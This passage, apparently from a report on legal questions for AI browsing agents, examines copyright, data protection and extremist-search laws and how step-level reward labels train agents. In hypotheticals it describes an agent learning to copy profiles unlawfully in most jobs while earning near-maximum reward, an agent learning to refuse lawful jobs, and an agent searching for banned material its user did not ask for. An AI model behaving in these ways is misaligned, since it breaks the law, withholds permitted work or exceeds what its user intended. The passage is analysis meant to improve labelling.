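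These precedents favour the agent even when the user is a company, but they do not cover every kind of analysis. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a competing legal research tool. The ruling went to appeal. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge in California ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. A labeller in the United States is therefore predicting how a court would weigh the facts, and a label of +1 or −1 does not record how confident the labeller is.

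### Kneschke v. LAION

German courts have examined a copying step of this kind in detail. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes datasets for AI training. Its LAION-5B dataset lists 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a text description. LAION started with an existing list of links and descriptions, downloaded the images in the second half of 2021, and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It kept the links and descriptions for the images that matched. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) includes a translation of much of the first judgment.

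One download was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Kneschke, which a stock agency had posted on its website. Under the agency's terms, which were on a separate page of the site, visitors could not "use automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access any content, whether to download, index or scrape it.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It found that the exception for temporary copies did not apply, because LAION had downloaded the images on purpose and any deletion followed from its own programming. A browsing agent that loads a page only to display it may qualify for that exception, but one that saves the page to a file probably does not. The court held that comparing an image with its description was text and data mining, because it produced information about a correlation. It also found that LAION had lawful access to the preview,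 because the agency had made it freely available.

LAION won under section 60d of the German Copyright Act, which implements Article 3. Compiling a dataset counted as scientific research because it was a step towards later knowledge. LAION gave the dataset away for free, and its purpose was not commercial even though companies could use the dataset too.

The court suggested, without having to decide, that the agency's terms were a valid reservation under section 44b, the German version of Article 4. It tended to regard a reservation in ordinary language as machine-readable if the technology available at the time of the copying could interpret it. LAION's own software had to process the image descriptions, which suggested that such technology existed in 2021. The judges also saw a contradiction in letting AI companies build ever better language models under the exception without expecting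 them to use such models to read reservations.

On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court upheld the result but disagreed about the terms. According to its press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), Kneschke could rely on his agency's reservation, but it did not have the required form, so section 44b also protected LAION. According to the law firm summary in CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, software could capture the reservation, which was in the terms and in the site's source code. To be machine-readable, the reservation also had to be something that software could interpret, so that an automated process would leave the content alone. Kneschke had not proved that software could do this in late 2021, and the court noted that generative AI systems with this ability were released only at the end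 of 2022.

A company making the same comparison in 2021 might also have won, although the court counted LAION's non-commercial status in its favour when weighing the two sides' interests. CMS add that the outcome could change if a dataset stored the works permanently or served a purely commercial purpose. The agent's folder differs from LAION's dataset in this respect because it contains the full text of the articles, while LAION published only links.

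The date of the copying also matters for today's agents. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about identical copying in 2025, after language models had become widely available. An agent built on a language model can read a "no bots" clause and act on it, so its developer would struggle to argue that no machine could interpret it. A labeller who applied the Hamburg result from 2021 to a browsing step from 2026 could therefore give the wrong label, even if the site's wording was the same.

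Other national courts have disagreed about the form a reservation must take. According to Open Future, the Amsterdam District Court held in late 2024 that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a scraping ban in a policy on a public web page. Neither case concerned AI training. All three courts were interpreting provisions from the same directive, so labeling a step only "EU, Article 4" does not settle whether ordinary website terms count as a reservation.

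The question has since reached Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to its press release, translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Janisch reported on the hearing in *Hat KI wirklich immer Vorfahrt?* (*Süddeutsche Zeitung*). Six days later, Preiss wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of their decision. If they refer the case, an answer will probably take more than a year.

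### robots.txt as a legal signal

The agency could have avoided much of the argument in Hamburg by stating its refusal in a robots.txt file, a short text file at a standard address on a website. The file names crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, and lists the parts of the site they should not fetch. A crawler that ignores the file can still open those pages. According to The IPKat (2024), a blog on intellectual property law, most of the oral argument at first instance was about the opt-out, and LAION wanted owners to use robots.txt or a similar format.

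A company's agent in the EU should treat a robots.txt rule that covers it as a strong sign that Article 4 does not permit the copying. But the file was designed to control crawling and does not mention data mining. It may also name only one company's crawler, so a labeller has to decide whether a ban on a well-known training crawler applies to an agent that a user has sent to read the page.

Newer formats let websites set rules for particular uses as well as particular crawlers. According to Open Future, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, introduced an extension of robots.txt in September 2025 with separate signals for AI training, AI input and search. Really Simple Licensing, a format backed mainly by American publishers, added a category for all automated processing. The agent's count is not AI training, but it could be AI input if a language model reads the articles.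 If a simple word-counting program reads them instead, the count might fall only under the broader category in Really Simple Licensing. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, was trying to agree on common terms, but by December 2025 its draft defined only two, and both were still in dispute.

The absence of a robots.txt rule is weaker evidence that the copying is lawful. The Danish ruling and the first Hamburg judgment both support reservations in ordinary language. In European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the council's director says that an opinion by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, also supports clear reservations in website terms that modern AI can understand. The council represents publishers, who would benefit from this reading, and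 the opinion does not bind the court. A cautious labeller would still check the terms page before entering +1 for a company.

A university in the EU can rely on Article 3 despite a robots.txt file, because owners cannot reserve their rights against scientific research, as heise online's *AI Training* reports in its coverage of the appeal. Section 29A of the British act also gives owners no opt-out, and it makes contract terms unenforceable if they prevent the permitted copying. Both exceptions still require lawful access.

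In Japan, 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs suggests that an owner's objection alone does not make analysis unlawful. Bypassing a robots.txt block may do so, however, if the site's owner sells the content as a database for analysis or is likely to. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had broken the US law against circumventing access controls by ignoring robots.txt, reasoning that the file is only a request for crawlers to stay away. The same robots.txt rule can therefore determine the label for a company in Germany but be almost irrelevant for one in the United States.

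A policy can learn from a robots.txt file, as it can from the popup that Amazon showed to shopping agents, provided that the software running the agent fetches the file before opening any article and includes it in the agent's input. If only the labeller checks the file, the labels will appear as inconsistent as they do when the agent's input omits the country. The developer should also store the version of the file in force on the day of the visit, since a site can change it overnight.

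### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A British case also involved LAION-5B. Stability AI, a company based in London, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on images from the dataset, including many from the picture agency Getty Images. Getty sued in London, but during the trial in June 2025 it dropped its claim that the training had infringed its copyright, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. British copyright law restricts copying in the United Kingdom, so a claim about copying on computers abroad had little chance.

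Getty kept a narrower claim, that Stability had imported or distributed an "infringing copy" by offering the finished model in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as software, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store Getty's images. Getty won a limited part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks in some generated images, and received permission to appeal on the copyright point.

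The same reasoning applies to a browsing agent. If a London company's agent runs in a data centre in Virginia and saves the 400 articles there, the copying takes place in the United States, and fair use is the natural starting point. If the agent then sends the company only a table of word counts, no copy of an article reaches Britain. If it sends the articles themselves, the company's computer makes new copies in London, where section 29A doesn't cover commercial work. Getty's defeat would not help the company, because the folder stores the articles' full text.

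Running the agent on the provider's computers weakened the provider's defence under American hacking law for the shopping click, but running it in the United States may help a British user when the step is copying a page. A labeller therefore cannot apply one rule about which computer the agent runs on to every kind of step.

Legislators can also regulate companies over copying done abroad. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for respecting reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, and under the Act's recitals this should apply wherever the training takes place. The duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market. It does not make German copyright law apply to a copy made in Virginia, so a labeller who checks only for copyright infringement would miss the duty.

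### The same step for a university and a company

The table assumes that the agent copies the 400 articles in the country shown, that anyone can read them without a password, and that the agent keeps the copies only for this analysis. The university project is non-commercial, and the company wants the counts for market research.

| Place of copying | University user | Company |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lawful under Article 3, even if the site objects | Lawful under Article 4 unless the site has validly reserved its rights; courts disagree about the form |
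| United Kingdom | Lawful under section 29A, with acknowledgement where practical | Probably unlawful without a licence |
| Japan | Lawful under Article 30-4 unless it unreasonably prejudices the owner | Same rule as for the university |
| Singapore | Lawful under section 244 if its conditions are met | Same rule as for the university |
| United States | Probably fair use | Probably fair use for counting, less clear if the result competes with the articles |

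Whether the copying is done for a university or a company matters most in Britain and the EU, while in Japan and Singapore the same rule applies to both. An agent trained only on university tasks would therefore be given many examples of lawful copying in Britain that teach it the wrong behaviour for a company there.

The agent may not know which column applies to its task. An instruction to count terms in news articles can read the same whether a student or a marketing department writes it, and a university email address is only a clue, since universities also carry out commercial projects. The organisation and purpose behind the task are then hidden context, like the user's country. Supplying only the country would still leave the labels for Britain looking inconsistent.

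### When a later step decides the label

Sometimes the missing facts do not exist yet when the agent copies the articles, because they depend on what it does next. It might delete the articles, email them to a client, use them to train a model or quote long passages in its answer. The countries differ in whether such a later act is a separate wrong or affects the legal status of the original copy.

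In Britain, under subsection 2 of section 29A, a person infringes copyright by transferring the copy to someone else without the owner's permission or by using it for another purpose. The −1 therefore fits most naturally on that later step. The University of Sheffield accordingly tells researchers never to share the copied texts but lets them publish findings such as word frequencies. Article 49 of Japan's Copyright Act similarly treats a person who later uses such a copy for enjoyment as having reproduced the work at that point.

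Singapore's act permits the copying only if the copy is used for "no other purpose" and the limits on sharing are respected. If the agent breaks one of these conditions a week later, a labeller could have to reconsider the original copying step, because it isn't obvious whether the copying becomes unlawful retroactively or only the later use is unlawful. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) has a section on the consequences of breaking a condition, and others on territorial scope and outsourcing the analysis. Outsourcing matters for a browsing agent because its provider, rather than the user, may be making the copies.

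American courts look at each use separately. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A labeller could decide that saving the articles for the count is fair and still give −1 to a later step that republishes them.

The reasoning in the first Hamburg judgment suggests that the label for copying should not depend on possible later uses. The court separated compiling a dataset, training a model on it and using the model to create new content. Nobody could foresee at the first stage how well the training would work or what the model would produce, so the judges refused to base the dataset's legality on such predictions. A Munich court drew on the same three stages in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised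 by ChatGPT* reports that the court did not accept the memorised lyrics as data mining, because they remained in the model as copies. If the company in the example later trained a model on its folder, that training would need its own label.

The agent's written answer may also infringe a publisher's rights. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v. Google* concerns a Hungarian publisher whose articles Google's chatbot Gemini allegedly retrieved and reused. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he thinks that an answer may infringe a press publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's expression that the user no longer needs the original. Reporting the article's facts does not infringe those rights. It also matters whether the chatbot got around an effective barrier, such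 as a paywall. An agent could therefore copy the 400 articles lawfully under Article 4 and then write either a lawful table of counts or an unlawful substitute for several of them.

Which step gets the penalty affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent unlawfully sends the whole folder to an outside client in 40% of the training runs in which it saves the articles. If the labeller puts the penalty on the earlier copying step, the worked example's formula gives that step an average reward of 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. The agent learns not to save articles, even for the 60% of tasks in which it would have kept them private. If it sends the folder in only 25% of the runs, the average reward for copying is 0.25, and the agent keeps copying. Because the sending step itself has no penalty, the agent learns nothing specific about sending from the labels.

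Giving +1 to the copying and −2 to the sending avoids both problems, because the agent can observe that it is about to send a file to a client. Many training methods also credit a step with the rewards that follow it, so the penalty for sending would at first lower the value of copying, but that effect should fade as the agent learns to stop sending. This labelling follows the British statute closely. It is also reasonable for Singapore, because an agent that never sends the folder doesn't break the condition on sharing, however a court would treat the original copy.

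Judging the copying by a later step works only if the labeller can see that step. A user may forward the folder of copies a month after the agent has finished, and the training log will not record it. The developer can then judge the copying only by the purpose the user gave and the facts known at the time. A label such as "lawful if the copies stay with the user and serve only this analysis" would preserve the assumption, but the agent's reward is a number, which cannot include the condition.

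## Collecting facts about a named person: when data protection law follows the data

Under copyright law, the agent was free to take facts from the 400 newspaper articles. But some of those facts are about people, and data protection law can restrict the use of information about an identifiable person even when it is true and public. Suppose that in the bridge task the agent opens the chief engineer's public profile on a professional networking site, copies her employer, past jobs and town, and adds them to a file about her. Whether this step is legal can depend on where the user is, where the engineer is, and why the user wants the file. To separate these factors, let the user and the engineer each be in either Ohio or Lyon, and let the user be either a curious private person or a company that may want to hire her.

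### Two ways to come under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data. Article 4 defines processing to include collecting, recording, storing and consulting data, so both opening a person's profile and copying from it can count.

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, such as an office, wherever the processing takes place. A company in Lyon that orders the file is therefore covered even if the agent runs in Virginia and the engineer lives in Ohio.

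The second paragraph applies to organisations with no establishment in the EU, but only when they process data about people in the EU. The processing must also relate to offering those people goods or services, or to monitoring their behaviour within the EU. Whether the GDPR applies to a company in Ohio can therefore depend on the engineer's location alone.

Looking into a possible recruit is not clearly either an offer of services or monitoring. In its guidelines on Article 3, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, considers a similar case, in which a company in Monaco pays staff who live in France and Italy. The board concludes that this is neither. It adds that collecting data about people online is not automatically monitoring, and that this depends on the purpose and any later profiling. Recital 24 of the GDPR mentions profiling people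 to make decisions about them, which is close to what a recruiter does. An agent that notes the engineer's current employer is probably not monitoring her, but one that gathers her posts, career moves and contacts to rank her against other candidates may well be.

### Private curiosity

Article 2 exempts processing "by a natural person in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under Recital 18, the activity must have no connection to professional or commercial work, and examples include social networking and keeping addresses. A user in Lyon who has read about the bridge and wonders where the engineer studied can probably rely on this exemption. A company cannot, nor can a freelance consultant who looks her up to win a contract.

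The exemption probably does not apply if the agent posts the engineer's details online, even if the user's motive is private. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the same exemption, then in an earlier law, to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public web page.

The table shows whether the GDPR applies to the user, assuming that a private user keeps the file private and that the Ohio company has no office in the EU.

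| User | Engineer | Private curiosity | Company considering her for a job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Ohio | No | No |
| Ohio | Lyon | No, because of the household exemption | Yes, if building the file relates to monitoring |
| Lyon | Ohio | No, because of the household exemption | Yes |
| Lyon | Lyon | No, because of the household exemption | Yes |

The GDPR may apply to the agent's provider even when the user is exempt, because Recital 18 keeps it in force for those who supply the means for personal activities. An American provider that sells its agent to people in Lyon is offering a service in the EU, but it is less clear whether the regulation also covers what the agent collects about somebody who is not a customer. In the British case *Soriano*, Lord Justice Warby assumed that it could, provided the person is in the EU and the processing relates to the service, but he remarked that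 nobody had argued the point. Both the assumption and the remark appear in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). If he was right, the engineer's location can matter for the provider.

### A legal basis for public data

A "yes" in the table means that the step is lawful only if the company has one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The profile being public is not one of them. A recruiter would usually rely on the legitimate interests basis. For that basis to apply, the company must have a lawful and specific interest, the data must be necessary for it, and the engineer's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

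The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a consultation draft on 7 July, apply this test to public data. The draft covers only private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, so it does not govern an agent looking up one engineer. But its reasoning about public data is based on the same articles, so a labeller can use it with some caution.

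According to the EDPB, putting personal data on an open web page is not consent to scraping, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file. Scrapers need to identify a legal basis before they start. Whether the data was public matters later, when they weigh their interests against those of the people described. As a "rule of thumb", people who made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it, though not in every situation or for every purpose.

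Two of the board's examples involve people who upload data to a sharing platform. The first platform is open, does not prohibit scraping and warns users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect AI developers to collect the data. The second blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development with users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect this collection. An engineer could make the same choices on both platforms. The board also suggests leaving out data behind a login and some data that is technically open, such as entries in an online directory where anyone can look up a person's address.

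In 2017, the EDPB's predecessor gave employers more specific advice on recruitment. It warned them not to assume that they may use a candidate's social media profile just because it is public. It said they should consider whether the profile is for business or private use, and collect only what is relevant to the job. The engineer's list of past projects would probably pass this test, but her holiday photographs would not.

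Article 14 also requires a company that obtains someone's data from another source to inform that person, normally within a month. A company is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB would not apply the exemption to a developer that had collected recent posts from 5,000 forum members whose names and email addresses were known. A company with a file on one engineer would probably not qualify either. French labour law is stricter and bars employers from collecting personal information about a job candidate by a method they have not told the candidate about beforehand. For the company in Lyon, the label may therefore depend on whether someone has informed the engineer, which her profile will not show.

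### What *hiQ v. LinkedIn* settled

The same step looks much safer under American law, and *hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the case people usually cite. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction that let it continue. The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court asked it to reconsider. Because the judges were reviewing only a preliminary injunction, they concluded only that scraping public pages was likely not hacking.

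LinkedIn had also cited its members' privacy. More than 50 million of them had used a setting that stops the site from announcing changes to their profiles, as a person planning to leave a job might. The judges saw little evidence that people with public profiles expected the information in them to stay private, and gave more weight to the danger that hiQ would go out of business. But the members were not parties to the case, and the judges noted that claims for breach of contract, copyright infringement or breach of privacy might remain. LinkedIn eventually won on contract. The ruling therefore supports a positive label for opening the engineer's profile as far as hacking law is concerned, but it does not establish that a company may keep a file on her, which is the main question in Lyon.

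That second question is closer to settled in California. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents rights over data that larger businesses hold about them, but its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information, including information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made available to the general public. An engineer's open profile would normally qualify, so the act's rules would not apply to the copied details. In Europe, the fact that the profile is public is only one consideration in the balancing test.

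The Californian wording is also easier for a labeller to apply, because a page usually contains some evidence of whether its owner made it public. But the exclusion does not cover biometric information, such as measurements of a face, that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

The purpose of the file can matter in Ohio too. A provider that compiles reports on people for employers may count as a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. If so, the employer needs the candidate's written permission before obtaining a report. This requirement generally does not apply when the employer does its own search, so the label may depend on whether the agent is the employer's tool or the provider's reporting service.

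### Clearview AI in the Netherlands and Britain

Clearview AI is the best-known test of how far these laws reach. The American company copies photographs of faces from public web pages, along with details such as the name and description on a social media profile. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, so clients can upload a photograph and find similar faces. According to the Upper Tribunal, the database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, and the company's scrapers did not bypass passwords or privacy controls.

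In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Clearview €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued. It found that the company had no legal basis for the database and had not properly informed the people in it. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or the rest of the EU, and did nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR. The regulator relied on the monitoring provision in Article 3, which does not require a company to have an office or customers in the EU. It also said that Clearview could not appeal because it had not objected to the decision. No Dutch court has therefore tested the reasoning. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France had each fined the company €20 million in 2022.

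Britain kept the GDPR's text in its own law after leaving the EU, and its courts have examined the jurisdiction question in much more detail. In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that the ICO also ordered the company to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had. By then all of Clearview's clients were outside Britain, where a trial of its service had ended in 2020.

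Clearview disputed jurisdiction on two main grounds. It argued that it did not monitor anyone, since its software only sorted faces and its clients did any monitoring later. It also argued that those clients were doing the work of foreign states, which British law should not regulate. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal rejected the first argument because it considered Clearview's work closely related to its clients' monitoring. But the tribunal found that the work for foreign states put Clearview outside the regulation, so Clearview won.

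The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. The judges held that a private company does not escape the GDPR by serving foreign governments. They went further than the lower tribunal by finding that Clearview itself monitors people. They said monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody can later use it to profile a person. They compared this to a hotel that films its lobby, which monitors its guests even if nobody watches the recording. The related monitoring only had to concern people in Britain, wherever the company or its clients were.

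This reading could cover the Ohio company's file on an engineer in Britain, although a single file is far smaller than a database of billions of faces. The judges accepted that gathering data about behaviour would probably not be enough on its own, but Clearview also organised the data by person and kept it ready for searches. An agent that copies one job title into a note does much less, while one that maintains a searchable folder on each candidate does something similar on a small scale. The ruling is useful guidance for an engineer in Lyon, but it does not bind French courts, even though the judges interpreted the EU regulation as well as the British one.

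The ruling settled only whether the regulator could act, and the judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the rules. Before the tribunal could do so, the company took the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists the grounds: whether Clearview monitors anyone, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states puts that work outside the regulation. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, so a careful labeller would treat the broad reading of monitoring as the current position in Britain, but not as settled.

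### Clearview in North America

Clearview has also had to settle cases in the United States. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting scans of a person's face, with no general exception for scans taken from public photographs. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued under that law, Clearview argued that Illinois could not regulate what the company did outside the state. A state judge refused to dismiss the case in 2021, and Clearview settled the following year, agreeing to stop offering its database to most private businesses and individuals nationwide.

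In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate settlement that gave people whose faces were in the database a claim to 23% of the company, a stake then valued at about $51.75 million. Neither settlement was a finding that Clearview had broken the law. But they show that a person's location within the United States can matter, because scanning the face of an engineer in Illinois carries a legal risk that scanning an Ohio engineer's face may not.

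According to *Beyond BC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, British Columbia's appeal court reached a clearer result on 18 February 2026, when it upheld the province's power to apply its privacy law to Clearview. Collecting residents' data is likely to create a sufficient connection with the province, even after a company has stopped doing business there. The court also accepted the privacy commissioner's narrow reading of the exemption for publicly available information. California has such an exemption too, but a labeller who knows only that a place exempts public data cannot tell whether the exemption covers a particular profile.

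### When nobody can tell where the person is

A developer can ask users for their country and look up where its own computers are, but the engineer has no account with the developer and may not know the agent exists. Her profile might give a town, but it could be out of date, and Article 3 depends on whether she is in the EU at the relevant time, not on her nationality or permanent home. A labeller who sees the same page as the agent has no better way to find out where she is.

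Clearview's records show how little web data can reveal about location. In January 2022, it estimated that only 2% of its images carried data about where they were taken. After the Illinois settlement, it tried to filter out images connected with the state, using this location data where it existed and otherwise relying on clues such as a server's Illinois IP address or the word "Chicago" or "Illinois" in a web address. A photograph of a Chicago resident with none of these signs would pass through the filter. An agent might learn an equally crude rule from its labels, such as avoiding profiles that mention Lyon. It would then skip the profile of an engineer in Lyon County, Nevada, but copy that of an engineer in France who lists only her employer.

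The British tribunals did not have to locate any particular person. Given the size of the database, the First-tier Tribunal considered it "inevitable" that some of the images showed people in Britain, and the Upper Tribunal accepted this inference. A step label concerns one profile, for which no such inference is available. Suppose that 1% of the profiles an Ohio recruiter's agent copies belong to people in the EU, and that copying those is unlawful. With the rewards from the worked example, copying a profile earns 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97 on average, so the agent learns to copy every one. If it copies 300 profiles for a job and their locations are independent, the chance that at least one belongs to somebody in the EU is

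1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The agent can therefore earn close to the maximum reward per step while breaking the law in about 95% of its jobs. If the labeller instead gave each job one label, and marked the job unlawful if copying any profile in it was unlawful, the average reward would be 1 − 3 × 0.95 = −1.85. The agent would learn to refuse such jobs, even though it could lawfully copy 99% of the profiles in them.

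Not knowing the location is also a weak legal defence. The Upper Tribunal was not persuaded by Clearview's argument that a foreign company cannot be expected to know what its clients do with search results, because Clearview had marketed its service for investigating people. The EDPB acknowledges that scrapers may struggle to determine whose data they hold, but still requires them to comply. *Regulating the Irreversible* (National Law Review, 2026), a commentary on the draft guidelines, lists this difficulty as one of three limits that the board concedes. A legally correct −1 for copying the engineer's profile can therefore act like noise in training, as it does when the user's country is hidden.

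Before copying the engineer's profile, the agent could try to find out where she lives by searching for her name, opening more pages about her and comparing any details about her home. Each of these steps also processes her data, and if she turns out to be in Lyon, the Ohio company may have needed a legal basis for the search that showed this. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company need not collect extra data to identify somebody just to comply with the regulation, but the article does not mention finding out where a known person is.

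## Searching for banned material: Russia and Britain

In the earlier examples, the agent acted on the pages it found by filling a basket, saving 400 articles or building a file on an engineer. Some laws apply as soon as a person types a query or opens a page. Suppose a historian of political violence asks an agent how armed groups in eastern Europe recruited members after 2014. The agent splits the question into a dozen searches and opens the most promising results. In Russia, the user could be fined for some of these steps. In Britain, opening certain pages without a reasonable excuse is a crime.

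### Russia's fine for searching

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, adopted the search law on 22 July 2025, and President Vladimir Putin signed it nine days later, according to the news site Caucasian Knot. It took effect on 1 September as Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offences, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Case Under Law Punishing Online Searches for 'Extremist' Content* (2025). It applies to people who intentionally search online for material they know to be extremist and gain access to it. The offence is administrative, not criminal. ateo.digital's *Law on Searching for Extremist Materials*, a company blog post, gives the fine as 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, or at most about $65.

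Russia's Ministry of Justice publishes the Federal List of Extremist Materials, which has more than 5,000 entries, including books, leaflets, songs and videos. The list includes Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and publications by Jehovah's Witnesses. In July 2025 the authorities added the posthumous memoir of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, published by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), reports that a court-ordered linguistic analysis had found that the book was intended to incite hatred towards the government. A historian of Nazism and a biographer of Navalny would both have reason to look for texts on the list.

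In December 2025 a court in the Urals fined Sergei Glukhikh, a 20-year-old former nurse, 3,000 roubles in the first known conviction. OVD-Info (2025), a Russian human rights group, reports that he had googled the Azov Brigade, a Ukrainian military unit, on the bus to work. Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025) reported that his internet provider had told the FSB, Russia's security service, about the search. But according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined $40 for Googling Extremist Content* (2025), a police officer later told the judge that an FSB officer on the bus had seen it. By late June 2026, Caucasian Knot had counted five cases under the article, two of them in Chechnya.

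Glukhikh's case is hard to label. The judge first sent it back because of a mix-up between Russia's databases of extremist materials, and the court eventually tried him only for googling the brigade. But a brigade is an organisation, and Russia lists banned organisations separately from banned texts. Read strictly, the article seems to permit a general search about Azov that leads to no listed text, yet a court fined him for what looks like such a search.

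The law is harder to apply when an agent does the searching than when a person searches on a phone. *Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offenses of the Russian Federation* (2026), a Russian law-journal article, says the law has no criteria for deciding whether the offence is a single act, a series of linked acts or a continuing one, and predicts contradictory rulings. If an agent runs twelve queries and opens thirty pages in two minutes, its user might therefore have committed one offence or many. The user may also not know which queries the agent chose. If the historian asked only about recruitment and the agent decided to look for a listed pamphlet, it is hard to say that the historian deliberately searched for it.

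### Section 58 of the Terrorism Act

Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 covers information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism", rather than a list of banned texts. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited this to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, such as instructions for making a bomb. Propaganda that only encourages terrorism falls outside the section.

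The original offence covered collecting, recording or possessing such information, so a person who watched a video online without saving it might have escaped liability. The Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019 added viewing or otherwise accessing it over the internet, and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. The government first proposed to punish only people who viewed such material three or more times, but the final text requires only one viewing. A search that doesn't lead the user to such material is not an offence under this section, so a labeller in London should judge the page view rather than the search before it.

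A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The 2019 act gives examples, including journalistic work, academic research, and neither knowing nor having reason to believe that the document contained such information. Other excuses can qualify too, so an amateur historian with no university post could still argue that theirs was reasonable. Once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

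The defence helps in court, but the police can still arrest a researcher and take her laptop while they check her explanation. So a labeller can correctly enter +1 for a step that exposes the user to a serious investigation. Article 13.53 has no express defence for research, although its penalty is far lighter than the British one.

### The historian in Moscow, London and New York

The United States has no general law against searching for or reading extremist writing, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. Federal law instead punishes acts such as giving material support to a designated terrorist group, or teaching people to make bombs with the intent that they be used in a violent crime. Prosecutors can still use a person's search history as evidence of intent.

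The table assumes that the historian and the agent's computer are both in the city shown, and it leaves copyright aside.

| Step | Moscow | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the Azov Brigade and open an encyclopedia article | Doubtful: apparently outside the wording, but close to the search that led to a fine | Lawful | Lawful |
| Find and open Navalny's memoir, knowing that it is on the Russian list | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
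| Open a terrorist group's bomb-making manual to study its methods | Unlawful if the historian knows it is listed; other laws may apply | Within section 58, but academic research is a defence | Lawful in itself |

If the historian is in Moscow and the agent runs in Virginia, the query comes from a computer in the United States. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool of its user, and by that reasoning the historian would still be the one searching. A Russian court may or may not agree.

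### Laws from a legitimate process

Even when a labeller fills in the Moscow column correctly, the developer still has to decide whether a reward should treat every enacted law as binding. A reward of −1 for opening Navalny's memoir would train the agent to keep the book from Russian readers, as the law intends.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for building legal duties into agents. It proposes agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. An agent that only follows its user's intentions will help a criminal, and ethical rules chosen by a developer impose the views of a small and unrepresentative group. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a better constraint because, in a republic, it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. New laws need broad support, and courts can strike them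 down or settle disputes about their meaning.

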